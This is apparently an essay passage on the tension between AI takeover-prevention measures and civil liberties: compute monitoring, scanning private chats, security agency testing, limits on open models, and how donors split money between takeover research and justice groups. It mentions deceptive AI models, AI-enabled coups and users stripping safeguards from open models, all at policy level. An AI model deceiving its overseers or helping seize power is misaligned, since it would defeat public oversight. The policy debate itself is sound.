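Some measures against takeover would give governments or companies powers that civil liberties groups have spent decades trying to limit. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger of a sudden catastrophe calls for central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI. Brauner and Chan suggest that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose.

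Monitoring computing power need not invade many people's privacy. A record that a company rented 50,000 chips for three months reveals little about any individual. Finding out what the chips were doing is more intrusive, and searching users' conversations for someone planning a biological attack is much more so. In 2021 more than 90 organisations, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked Apple to abandon a similar plan to scan iPhone photographs for images of child abuse. They agreed that the crime was terrible, but feared that governments would make Apple search for other material once the system existed. Apple dropped the plan the following year. The same objection would apply to scanning private chats for signs of catastrophe.

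Work with security agencies causes a second conflict. These agencies have secret intelligence and experts in weapons and hacking, which makes them natural partners for anyone testing dangerous models, but they also run many of the surveillance programmes that the ACLU challenges in court. When the Biden administration issued rules on AI in national security in October 2024, the ACLU said they lacked important protections and warned against letting the agencies police themselves. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's later tests of Mythos 5 were valuable to people worried about takeover, but it no longer served people concerned about bias, which it had once been expected to study.

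The sharpest disagreement may be over open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall one after finding it is dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards, so many researchers who study AI takeover want limits on the open release of the most capable models. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology joined Mozilla and other groups in urging the US commerce secretary to protect openness in AI. Openness makes it easier to check models for bias. It also leaves less power with a few large firms, which should matter to anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup.

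A compromise is possible on each issue. Governments could require reports on only the largest training runs and demand a warrant before anyone reads a user's messages. They could assign testing to a civilian agency. They could also restrict only models that fail a specific safety test, and give outside auditors access to those models. These compromises would reduce the conflict, but a takeover researcher who thinks a single leaked model could be fatal might find them too weak.

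### What the overlap means for the budget

Two grants show how different the work can be. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution for alignment research. If it succeeds, the research might eventually make court software more reliable, but it won't get anyone out of jail sooner in the next few years. In 2019 the same funder, under its old name, gave $3 million to Essie Justice Group, a group led by women with relatives in prison. That grant could help families and change how a state treats defendants. It might also strengthen democracy slightly, but it wouldn't help anyone detect a deceptive model.

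The effect of moving money between the two causes depends on how much their work overlaps. Suppose each dollar spent on either cause does a twentieth as much for the other cause as a dollar given to it directly. Moving $1 million from takeover research to justice groups would then give justice work a net gain worth $950,000 and takeover research an equal loss. Each figure would fall to $500,000 if the overlap were a half, and to zero only if the overlap were complete.

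For most current spending, the overlap is probably closer to a twentieth than a half. Of the $566 million that private donors gave to AI safety in 2025, at least $351 million, or about three-fifths, came from Coefficient for technical research, security and training. Political spending could do more to serve both ends, but it doesn't always. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates in the 2026 elections. Donors said they were motivated more by fear that industry money would silence candidates than by specific policies. A candidate they supported might vote for tests of advanced models and also for more police cameras.

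The best joint projects are fairly cheap. A fund of $50 million a year for defending state laws, protecting whistleblowers and building independent audit bodies would take less than 3 per cent of the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Donors on both sides have good reason to pay for that work first. They would then have to decide how to spend the other 97 per cent, where giving more to one cause still mostly means giving less to the other.
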